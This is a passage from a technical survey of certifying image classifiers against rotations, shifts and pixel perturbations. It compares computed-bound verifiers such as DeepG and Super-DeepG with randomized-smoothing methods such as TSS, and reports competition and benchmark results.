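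A network's size alone does not determine how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN answered all 18 questions about it. Some of these questions allowed changes to only a few pixels, so most of the network's ReLUs had inputs whose sign was known. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, yet 77 of their 200 questions remained unsolved even at a limit of 1/255. Transformers multiply quantities that all depend on the image and use several kinds of curved function. Straight lines fit these operations less closely than they fit a ReLU.

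No verifier proved robustness in any of the 45 cases tested on the traffic-sign networks, whose weights are mostly rounded to 1 or −1 so that they can run on small devices. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of those cases, so most of the proofs failed because the networks were not robust rather than because of a weakness in the verifier.

#### Wrong answers

A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about vision transformers, compared with 123 from α,β-CROWN. The competition had no good way to check these proofs, because it counted a claimed proof as correct unless another program found a counterexample. The α,β-CROWN team had removed images on which a strong PGD attack succeeded from this test, so few or no counterexamples remained. Elsewhere in the competition, ACT gave ten answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample.

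Even the winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one incorrect answer, on a test whose designers had hidden counterexamples from ordinary attacks. NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, gave 94 incorrect answers in the main track, mostly on a test with networks that classify sentences. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is to require programs to output proofs that a separate program can check.

Rounding is another source of error. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds nearly every result when it runs the network. If the smallest margin is very close to zero, a proof that holds in exact arithmetic may fail for the network that actually runs. PyRAT, which placed third, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

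### Why rotation needs its own bounds

All of these methods need a description of the possible inputs. For a pixel attack, the description is easy because each pixel value can vary independently by up to ε. When a picture rotates, one angle determines all the pixel values together.

A program could still compute the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes as the picture turns, and pass these intervals to a verifier. The difficulty is that the intervals also allow combinations of values that no rotation produces. A shift shows this most simply. Suppose a black image has one white pixel, with the value 1, and the attacker may move the image to the right by any distance t between 0 and 1 pixel. Bilinear interpolation then gives

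value at the old position = 1 − t

value one pixel to the right = t

The two pixel values, 1 − t and t, always add up to 1. Treating them as separate intervals from 0 to 1 also allows an image where both pixels are black. If the network's margin is the sum of the two values minus 0.5, the true margin is 0.5 after every shift, but the intervals give a lower bound of −0.5. Even an exact solver cannot improve this bound if it uses the intervals, because the black image has a margin of −0.5. If the program keeps the formulas instead, t cancels out of the sum and the bound is 0.5.

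The indoor test in VNN-COMP shows the drawback of giving each pixel its own interval. Verifiers do well on the test, but its typical camera movements are a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, which is 20,000 times smaller than 5 degrees, or a displacement of a hundredth of a millimetre.

### DeepG: straight lines in the angle

Rotations give pixel values more complicated formulas than 1 − t. As the angle changes, the point in the original picture that supplies a pixel's value moves along an arc, and the formula for the value changes whenever that point crosses from one group of four neighbouring pixels to the next. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunovic, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepG, a system that bounds each pixel's value above and below by linear functions of the angle.

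Take a pixel whose value rises steadily from 0.2 at 0 degrees to 0.5 at 1 degree, then falls steadily to 0.4 at 2 degrees. DeepG does not know the whole curve, so it first samples some angles and fits a line below the samples. Among all the lines that stay at or below every sample, it picks the one with the smallest average gap. With samples at 0, 1 and 2 degrees, the line is

lower line = 0.2 + 0.1θ

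This line is correct at the three samples, but the pixel's value could dip below it between them. To rule this out, DeepG bounds how fast the value can change. If the pixel is 14 pixels from the centre of the picture, the point that supplies its value moves by about 0.24 pixels per degree. Neighbouring pixels differ by at most 1, so the value changes by at most about 0.35 per degree, allowing for diagonal movement. The line rises by 0.1 per degree, so the gap between the value and the line can change by at most 0.45 per degree.

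DeepG then divides the range of angles into small parts and measures the gap at the middle of each. With five parts of 0.4 degrees, the smallest of these gaps is 0.04, and no angle is more than 0.2 degrees from a midpoint. So everywhere in the range,

gap ≥ 0.04 − 0.45 × 0.2 = −0.05

Lowering the line by 0.05 makes it a true lower bound for all angles from 0 to 2 degrees, including those DeepG never sampled. With fifty parts, lowering it by 0.005 is enough. DeepG finds the upper line the same way and raises it where necessary.

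This argument resembles the one for closing the gaps in a grid of attacks, but it limits how fast the pixels can change instead of the margin. That makes a real proof possible, because the limit for pixels follows from the formulas for rotation and interpolation, whereas GeoRobust has to estimate the limit for the margin of a whole network.

The verifier now treats the angle as the input to the network. Each pixel lies between two lines in θ, and DeepPoly carries these lines through the layers to get a lower bound on the margin. Straight lines fit the pixel values poorly over a wide range of angles, so DeepG divides the range into pieces and repeats the procedure for each one. The image gets a certificate only if this bound is positive on every piece.

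### Better-fitting bounds or narrower pieces

This approach can produce more certificates by following the pixel values more closely within each piece or by using more pieces.

Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, took the first route, using several lines on each side. The pixel's value must lie below all the upper lines and above all the lower ones. For the pixel that rises and then falls, the two upper lines 0.2 + 0.3θ and 0.6 − 0.1θ follow its value exactly. A single upper line cannot do this; a flat line at 0.5, for instance, is 0.3 too high at 0 degrees. More lines don't help on the lower side here, because the allowed region must be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

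Batten and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST digits rotated by up to 30 degrees, with the range divided into ten pieces. Of 98 digits that the network classified correctly when upright, DeepG had certified 86. They certified 89 with single lines and a more exact verifier, and 91 with two lines on each side, so more than half of the gain came from the verifier. The extra lines help more on wide pieces. When they treated a rotation of up to 10 degrees as a single piece, they certified a small convolutional network on 48% of 50 test digits with two lines on each side and on 20% with one.

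Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) took the second route in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*. They returned to a separate interval for each pixel, despite its faults, and made the calculation fast enough to use a very large number of pieces. On a very narrow piece, each pixel hardly changes, so the impossible combinations stay close to real rotations. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees, Cohen and colleagues ran this verifier with pieces of 0.0002 degrees, or 100,000 pieces per image, in about a second.

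The interpolation weights depend only on the rotation angle and the image size, so the program saves time by computing them once and applying them to a whole batch of images. It also skips the weights that are zero, typically more than 99% of them, because each new pixel depends on only a few old ones.

This was fast enough to use during training. Each time an image is used, the program picks a random angle, computes the worst-case scores for a narrow range around it, and adds them to the loss as in other certified training. Over many passes, the random angles cover the whole range. The table compares the resulting networks with networks that were trained on PGD attacks and randomly transformed images, then verified with DeepG. Yang and colleagues tested their own networks on 10,000 images, but DeepG was too slow to verify more than 100.

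| Test | Training and verifier | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, up to 30° | PGD, then DeepG | 99.1% | 86.0% |
| MNIST, up to 30° | Certified training, fast intervals | 99.1% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-10, up to 10° | PGD, then DeepG | 71.2% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10, up to 10° | Certified training, fast intervals | 80.5% | 63.2% |

On the 100 CIFAR-10 images that DeepG verified, certified training also reached 65% and gave higher clean accuracy.

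The fast intervals work well only for networks trained to suit them. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD, Cohen and colleagues found that the share of images these intervals certified stopped rising at 23%, even with ten million pieces per image and more than seven minutes of computing. Their own method certified 65% of the same images in 1.9 seconds with twenty pieces.

### Super-DeepG

Cohen and colleagues kept DeepG's straight lines and made them fast enough to compute for many pieces. DeepG is slow because it fits the lines for each pixel with a general-purpose optimisation program and then refines the correction step by step, repeatedly splitting the part of the range with the worst bound.

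Super-DeepG replaces the fitting with a formula. The best lower line must touch at least one of the samples, because otherwise raising it would reduce the average gap. For each sample, a short formula gives the best slope for a line through that point. The program computes all these candidate lines and keeps the best one, processing every pixel at the same time on a graphics processor. Instead of refining step by step, it divides each piece into equal parts from the start. About 250 parts per degree were enough to keep the error on MNIST pixels near 0.001.

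Ten samples gave lines nearly as good as 1,000 did. On CIFAR-10, switching from 1,000 samples to ten was enough to cut the time per image from 7.6 to 1.9 seconds without losing any certificates.

Narrower pieces increased the number of certified digits more than better-fitting bounds did. With 6-degree pieces, Super-DeepG certified 86 MNIST digits, fewer than the 91 certified by Batten and colleagues' method, which uses several lines. With 1-degree pieces, Super-DeepG certified 98 and took 0.4 seconds per digit, compared with 28.3 seconds for Batten and colleagues' method. DeepG also certified 98 with 1-degree pieces, but took 211 seconds per digit.

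The table shows Super-DeepG's results, each on 100 test images. None of these networks had certified training for rotations or other geometric changes.

| Images | Allowed change | Correct when unaltered | Certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation up to 30° | 98% | 98% | 0.4 |
| MNIST | Shift up to 1 pixel in each direction | 99% | 98% | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation up to 10° | 74% | 65% | 7.6 |
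| CIFAR-10 | Scaling up to 1% | 79% | 75% | 0.8 |
| TinyImageNet | Rotation up to 5° | 59% | 18% | 3.7 |
| TinyImageNet | Scaling up to 2% | 59% | 36% | 4.3 |

In the same study, DeepG took 2,390 seconds for each CIFAR-10 rotation, about 315 times as long as Super-DeepG, but it ran on an older machine. Yang and colleagues had measured 78 seconds for DeepG on the same range of rotations, with the same 65% certified. Compared with that 78-second time, Super-DeepG is about ten times as fast with 1,000 samples and about forty times as fast with ten samples.

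The result for TinyImageNet rotations is much weaker than the others. The method proves robustness for less than a third of the images the network classifies correctly, even though the range is just 5 degrees. Certified training has not yet solved this problem. Yang and colleagues' best TinyImageNet network for the same rotations had a certified accuracy of 17.4% and a clean accuracy of only 32.2%.

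### How the certified ranges compare with attacks

The certificates cover the full 30 degrees of rotation in Engstrom and colleagues' attack only for MNIST, and only without the shifts that the attack also allowed. They cover a third of that range for CIFAR-10 and a sixth for TinyImageNet.

Certifying rotations and shifts separately does not certify them together, and the combination fooled the ordinary MNIST network far more often than either did alone. A proof for the combination must cover the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift at once. Super-DeepG used pieces of 1 degree and 0.2 pixels for MNIST. With pieces of that size, the attacker's full range on MNIST or CIFAR-10 contains 60 × 30 × 30 = 54,000 pieces. At Super-DeepG's speed for rotations alone, checking them all would take about six minutes for an MNIST digit and nearly an hour and a half for a CIFAR-10 photograph.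 The real times would be longer, because each piece requires more calculation when three parameters vary.

These certificates also assume a particular way of rotating the picture, with bilinear interpolation and usually black borders. A tilted camera takes a new picture, and its corners show whatever is in the scene there. Yang and colleagues explain how to handle other kinds of border, but a proof about a rotated image file still only approximates a proof about a rotated camera.

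Cohen and colleagues, at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, want to verify networks that detect the runway as an aircraft lands. The certified ranges look more useful here than against an unrestricted attacker. Based on Theau and Ducoffe's ranges, a certificate for 5 degrees would cover many landings, but heavy turbulence requires one for 10 to 15 degrees, which Super-DeepG has reached only on small images.

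So far Super-DeepG has certified only classifiers, and its creators name object detection as the next step. A runway detector reports a position, so a proof must limit how far that position can move when the image rotates. Yang and colleagues proved similar limits for a network that predicts a car's steering angle from a photograph of the road. For rotations of up to 2 degrees, certified training gave an average error of 5.36 degrees on unrotated images and a proven average worst-case error of 8.05 degrees. With ordinary training on rotated images, the average error was 6.07 degrees, but the calculation could not rule out any steering angle between 90 degrees left and 90 degrees right.

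## Certificates from random sampling

Computed bounds tend to get looser as a network gets deeper. Randomized smoothing avoids this because it doesn't depend on the network's internal structure. It runs the network on many noisy copies of an image and returns the most frequent label. If that label has a large enough majority, a short proof shows that no small change to the image can alter the returned label. Engstrom and colleagues' similar vote over rotated copies came with no guarantee.

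### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the strongest possible guarantee of this kind. Other researchers had proposed the method and proved smaller radii. Write F for the ordinary network, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier G is

G(x) = the label that F is most likely to give to x + noise

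The noise changes each pixel value independently, following a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose F gives label A to x + noise with probability at least p, and p is above ½. Then G gives label A to every image x + δ with

‖δ‖₂ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

As before, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so with p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5 the radius is about 0.64.

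To see why, suppose an opponent can design F freely, as long as F gives label A to 90% of the noisy copies of x. The opponent picks a change δ and wants as few noisy copies of x + δ as possible to get label A. The copies of x and the copies of x + δ form two clouds of the same shape, with centres ‖δ‖₂ apart. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the opponent does best to give label A to the points that are most common in the first cloud relative to the second, which are those farthest in the direction opposite to δ. The worst possible network therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with label A on the side where x lies. The boundary must be 1.28σ, or 0.64, from x to leave 90% of the first cloud on that side.

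Moving the centre of the cloud towards the boundary reduces the share of copies labelled A, but never below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ)

where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. A change of length 0.4 leaves A with at least 68% of the copies. At 0.64 the share can fall to 50%, and A may lose its majority.

The proof uses only p, so it holds for a network of any size or design. Proving a larger radius would require knowing more about F, because the network with the flat boundary fails just beyond the certified radius. A real network's boundary is usually more favourable, so G may withstand larger changes than the certificate covers.

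### Estimating the majority

Computing p exactly for a neural network is infeasible, so the program estimates it from a sample:

```
given: image x, base classifier F, noise level σ, failure probability α

run F on 100 noisy copies of x
A = the most frequent label
run F on 100,000 new noisy copies of x
k = the number of new copies that F labels A
p = lower confidence bound on the probability of A, given k and α
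if p > ½: return A and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p)
otherwise: abstain
```

The program draws new copies for the second step because the most common label among the first 100 may have been overrepresented by chance, so reusing those copies could make the estimate too high. With α = 0.001, the confidence bound has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being too high. If 90,300 of the 100,000 copies get label A, the bound is about 0.90 and the radius is 0.64 for σ = 0.5. If the same share of only 1,000 copies gets label A, the bound is about 0.87 and the radius is 0.56.

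The number of copies also limits the radius the program can certify. If all n copies get label A, the lower bound on p is α^(1/n). For 100,000 copies, this gives a radius of about 3.8σ. A hundred times as many copies would raise it only to about 4.8σ.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − α, either the program abstains or G gives label A to every image within the radius. The 0.1% is the chance that an unlucky draw of noise makes the certificate wrong, in which case an attack within the radius might succeed every time. The certificate doesn't show that F alone is robust or that label A is correct.

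In everyday use, the program doesn't need to compute a radius for each image. It can take a smaller vote and abstain if the result is too close. On ImageNet, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's program took 0.15 seconds to make a prediction from 100 copies, with 65% accuracy. It abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays within the certified radius cannot change G's label, but may be able to make the program abstain by bringing the vote closer to a tie.

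### Results on ImageNet

The table shows the 2019 results for a ResNet-50 on 500 ImageNet photographs, with the best noise level for each radius.

| ℓ2 radius | Noise level σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

These networks were large for certification at the time, and no other method had produced certificates for full-size ImageNet photographs. Later researchers raised the figures through better training and other kinds of noise, according to *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021).

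More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture, so clean accuracy falls. The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. A 224 by 224 pixel photograph has 150,528 values, and noise with σ = 0.5 changes it by an ℓ2 distance of about 194. An ordinary network has not been trained on such pictures and may not recognise anything in them, so the team trained the base classifier on noisy images.

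Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds, and certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 15. On CIFAR-10, the team also compared smoothing with a method that computes bounds and trains the network to suit them. With the same small network design, smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii. It did better still with a 110-layer network, which was too large for the other method. Unlike training on noise, training for computed bounds restricts what a network can learn.

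### Small changes to every pixel

The certificates are much weaker in the ℓ∞ norm. Within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, an attacker can change a few pixels noticeably, but an attacker who changes all 150,528 values equally can move each by only a third of a brightness step. RobustBench's limit for ImageNet is four steps per value, which corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of up to 6.1.

Certifying a radius of 6.1 with 100,000 copies would require a σ of at least 1.6, even if every copy got the same label. That is more than the whole range from black to white, and clean accuracy is already down to 44% at σ = 1. *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) cites two papers from 2020 that describe this weakness in the ℓ∞ norm as a curse of dimensionality. Higher image resolution partly offsets the problem, because a large picture remains recognisable under noise that would obscure a small one.

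### Sampling shifts and angles

A moderate rotation changes the pixel values by far more than any of these radii, so pixel noise alone cannot certify a prediction against it. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) extends the theorem by sampling random transformations. The smoothed classifier rotates or shifts the picture by random amounts and takes a vote among the resulting predictions. The radius is then measured in degrees for rotations and in pixels for shifts.

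Random sampling can certify whole-pixel shifts that wrap around the image. Suppose the random shifts have a standard deviation of 5 pixels, rounded to whole pixels, and the network gives 90% of the shifted copies the same label. Then no shift shorter than 5 × 1.28 = 6.4 pixels can change the majority label.

The proof depends on shifts adding up exactly. If the attacker moves the picture 4 pixels to the right and the program then moves it by a random amount, the result is the original picture moved by 4 pixels plus that amount. The attack therefore only moves the centre of the bell curve from which the program draws its shifts. The comparison of two clouds then works as before, but in two dimensions instead of 150,528.

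Rotations do not add up in this way. When a program turns a picture by 15 degrees and then by another 15, it interpolates twice, and the result is not the same as a single turn of 30 degrees. A half-pixel shift shows the problem in a row of four pixels:

| Operation on the row 0, 1, 0, 0 | Result |
|---|---|
| Shift by half a pixel | 0, ½, ½, 0 |
| Shift by half a pixel again | 0, ¼, ½, ¼ |
| Shift once by a whole pixel | 0, 0, 1, 0 |

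The last two rows should match but differ by an ℓ2 distance of 0.61. So with rotations, the program takes its vote over pictures it could never have produced from the original, and the proof does not cover how the network labels them.

Rotating an image generally requires interpolation because its pixels lie on a fixed grid. A laser scanner records an object as a list of points, whose coordinates a program can rotate without interpolation. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) proves that if a classifier of such points ignores rotations and shifts, its smoothed version does too. A certificate for small changes then also covers every altered object that a rotation or shift would bring back into the certified region.

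### Treating the mismatch as a pixel attack

Fischer and colleagues repair the proof by smoothing twice. Suppose that rotating a given image in two steps and rotating it in one give results at most a distance E apart. If the classifier inside the vote is robust to every pixel change of length up to E, it gives both results the same label, and the argument for exact addition works again. They get such a classifier by smoothing the base network with pixel noise, and then smooth the result with random rotations.

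Each rotated copy therefore needs its own set of noisy copies. For one MNIST digit, the team used 200 rotations with 10,000 noisy copies of each, or two million in all. They also blurred the pictures and blacked out the corners to keep E small.

They offer three grades of guarantee, which differ in how they deal with E.

The heuristic version ignores the interpolation error, so it gives no guarantee. The team tested it with a modest attack, trying 100 random rotations of up to 30 degrees on each CIFAR-10 image and keeping the most harmful ones. An ordinary network classified 26% of the rotated images correctly, while the vote classified 85% of the same images correctly. But the team chose those rotations to fool the network without the vote, so an attack on the vote itself could do more damage.

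The distributional version estimates E in advance from a collection of images. The guarantee holds for most new images from the same source, but not necessarily for a particular one. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, the team certified 85% of MNIST digits and 25% of CIFAR-10 images, with an E that held for at least 99% of images. Estimating E separately for each test image gives better results, but the program cannot certify new images as they arrive. This variant certified 90% of images on MNIST and 16% on ImageNet. On ImageNet, bounding the error over all rotations took too long, so the team used the largest error among ten random rotations. Strictly, the ImageNet result covers only an attacker who picks rotations at random.

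The individual version gives a guarantee for the image the system receives, which an attacker may already have rotated. Rotating it back doesn't restore the original, so the program works out every original that could have produced it. For each pixel, it finds the positions the value could have come from at any allowed angle, and uses them to limit the possible values of the original's pixels. It then bounds E over all these possible originals.

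The team rotated MNIST digits by up to 10 degrees to fool the base network. The smoothed classifier labeled 82% of these rotated digits correctly, and for 81% of the digits, the program could certify that the label was the same as for the unseen original. This largely solves the problem of checking rotated images when a classifier is in use, but only for small pictures. The bounds on the original can be very loose, and the team reports no individual certificates for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet rotations.

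### Pixel noise at a grid of angles

Li and colleagues divide transformations into two groups. A transformation is resolvable if applying it twice always has the same effect as applying it once with some other setting. Brightness changes and Gaussian blur are both resolvable. Two successive Gaussian blurs, for example, equal a single blur whose squared width is the sum of theirs. Their framework, TSS, samples resolvable transformations directly, and the sampling distribution can be chosen to suit each transformation. For Gaussian blur, an exponential distribution gave larger certified ranges than a bell curve.

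Rotation and scaling are "differentially resolvable": one can get from one rotated picture to another by adding the right change to each pixel value. Additions of pixel values do compose exactly, so TSS never has to rotate a picture twice. It proceeds in three steps:

1. Rotate the original to each angle in a closely spaced grid.
2. Use pixel noise to certify an ℓ2 radius R around each rotated picture.
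3. Prove that every rotation between two grid angles lies within R of one of the pictures at those angles.

Suppose the certified radius is at least 0.64 at every grid angle, and rotating the picture changes it by an ℓ2 distance of at most 10 per degree. If the grid angles are 0.1 degrees apart, every rotation in the range is within 0.05 degrees of one, so the rotated picture is within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 of the picture at that grid angle. This is less than 0.64, so all the rotations are safe. Covering 30 degrees in each direction takes 601 angles.

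The third step needs a bound on how fast the picture changes as it rotates. TSS computes one from each pixel's distance to the centre and the differences between neighbouring pixels, then measures the actual distances between pictures at many more angles between those in the grid. On CIFAR-10, TSS used 556 grid angles and 200 more in each gap. The extra angles don't require running the network, and the calculation took less than two seconds per image.

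Running the network takes much longer, because each grid angle can need up to 10,000 noisy copies. To save time, the program stops sampling at an angle once the radius is clearly large enough, and stops work on the image at the first angle that fails. Certification still took up to about 200 seconds on CIFAR-10 and between 200 and 2,000 seconds on ImageNet.

TSS certified 30.4% of 500 ImageNet test photographs against rotations of up to 30 degrees. The table shows how this percentage depended on the amount of pixel noise.

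| Noise level σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, up to 30° |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55.6% | 9.8% |
| 0.50 | 46.2% | 30.4% |
| 1.00 | 32.2% | 20.0% |

Unlike Fischer and colleagues' ImageNet result, this one covers every angle in the range, including those an attacker would choose. But it assumes that the program blacks out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the picture. With this step, it doesn't matter how a rotation fills the corners, but about a fifth of a square image is lost.

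On ImageNet, an ordinary network of the same design classified 74.4% of the unaltered photographs correctly, 28 points more than the certified network. Under the team's strongest rotation attacks, the two scored almost the same, 37.0% for the ordinary network and 37.8% for the certified one. Smoothing therefore provided a proof of robustness but hardly improved accuracy under these attacks. The gain was much larger on CIFAR-10. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, the smoothed network scored 69.4% under attack, compared with 21.4% for the ordinary network, and had a certified accuracy of 63.6%.

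### Blurs, shifts and combinations

Some transformations have no formula simple enough for the calculations in TSS. For these, Hao and colleagues developed GSmooth, which trains a second network to imitate the transformation. They design this network so that the strength of the transformation enters as a sum, and they add noise at that point to make the proof work. GSmooth certified 44.6% of CIFAR-10 images against zoom blur, which TSS could not handle. On rotations of up to 10 degrees, GSmooth certified 65.6% and TSS certified 70.6%. GSmooth's guarantee depends on how closely the second network imitates the real transformation. The team did not test it on ImageNet.

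Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2023), in *General Lipschitz*, concentrate on combinations of resolvable transformations, so their method does not cover rotation. Their program estimates numerically how fast the vote can change as the transformations' settings change. On ImageNet, they certified 49% of photographs for shifts of up to 56 pixels in each direction, and measured 28% for TSS. The difference may be due more to the experimental setup than to the methods. Li and colleagues had reported 50.0% for TSS over a larger range, with shifts of up to 100 pixels in any direction, but they used 100,000 copies per image instead of 1,000.

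Combining transformations can lower certified accuracy. Korzh and colleagues certified 46% of photographs for shifts of up to 56 pixels combined with brightness changes. When they added contrast changes, certified accuracy was only 6%, even with shifts reduced to 15 pixels, because the vote was often too close for any certificate.

Whole-pixel shifts can be certified without random sampling. With black borders and shifts of up to 24 pixels in each direction, there are only 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible pictures, so a program can run the network on every one. The resulting certificate is certain and takes far fewer runs than a vote over 100,000 copies. This doesn't work for rotations, because there are infinitely many angles.

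### Compared with computed bounds

Sampling handles larger pictures and wider ranges of rotation. TSS certified rotations of up to 30 degrees on full-size ImageNet photographs, while Super-DeepG certified 18% of much smaller TinyImageNet pictures at 5 degrees. The two methods are close on CIFAR-10 for rotations of up to 10 degrees, where TSS certified 70.6% of images and Super-DeepG certified 65%, but Super-DeepG took only a few seconds per image. At 30 degrees, Li and colleagues found that TSS certified 63.6%, while the original DeepG certified 10.6% within a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. They did not compare TSS with Super-DeepG, which came later.

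Computed bounds give a stronger guarantee than sampled certificates. They hold with certainty, apart from rounding errors and bugs, and they apply to the network itself. A sampled certificate applies to the vote, so each prediction requires many runs of the network. A camera that must respond at once may not have time for a hundred runs per frame. If a program certifies 10,000 images with α = 0.001, up to about ten of the sampled certificates may also be wrong by chance.

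Bugs have affected both approaches. Fischer and colleagues corrected their published results after two members of the TSS team found an error in the code, and the TSS team fixed an error in an early version of its own program.

Neither approach has yet dealt with the full attack of Engstrom and colleagues on large photographs. TSS certifies rotations combined with brightness changes and very small pixel changes, but its results don't cover rotations combined with shifts. Extending its grid to include shifts would take a lot of computation. If 600 angles are enough for rotation alone, adding every whole-pixel shift of up to 24 pixels in each direction gives 600 × 2,401, or about 1.4 million pictures, each of which may need thousands of noisy copies.
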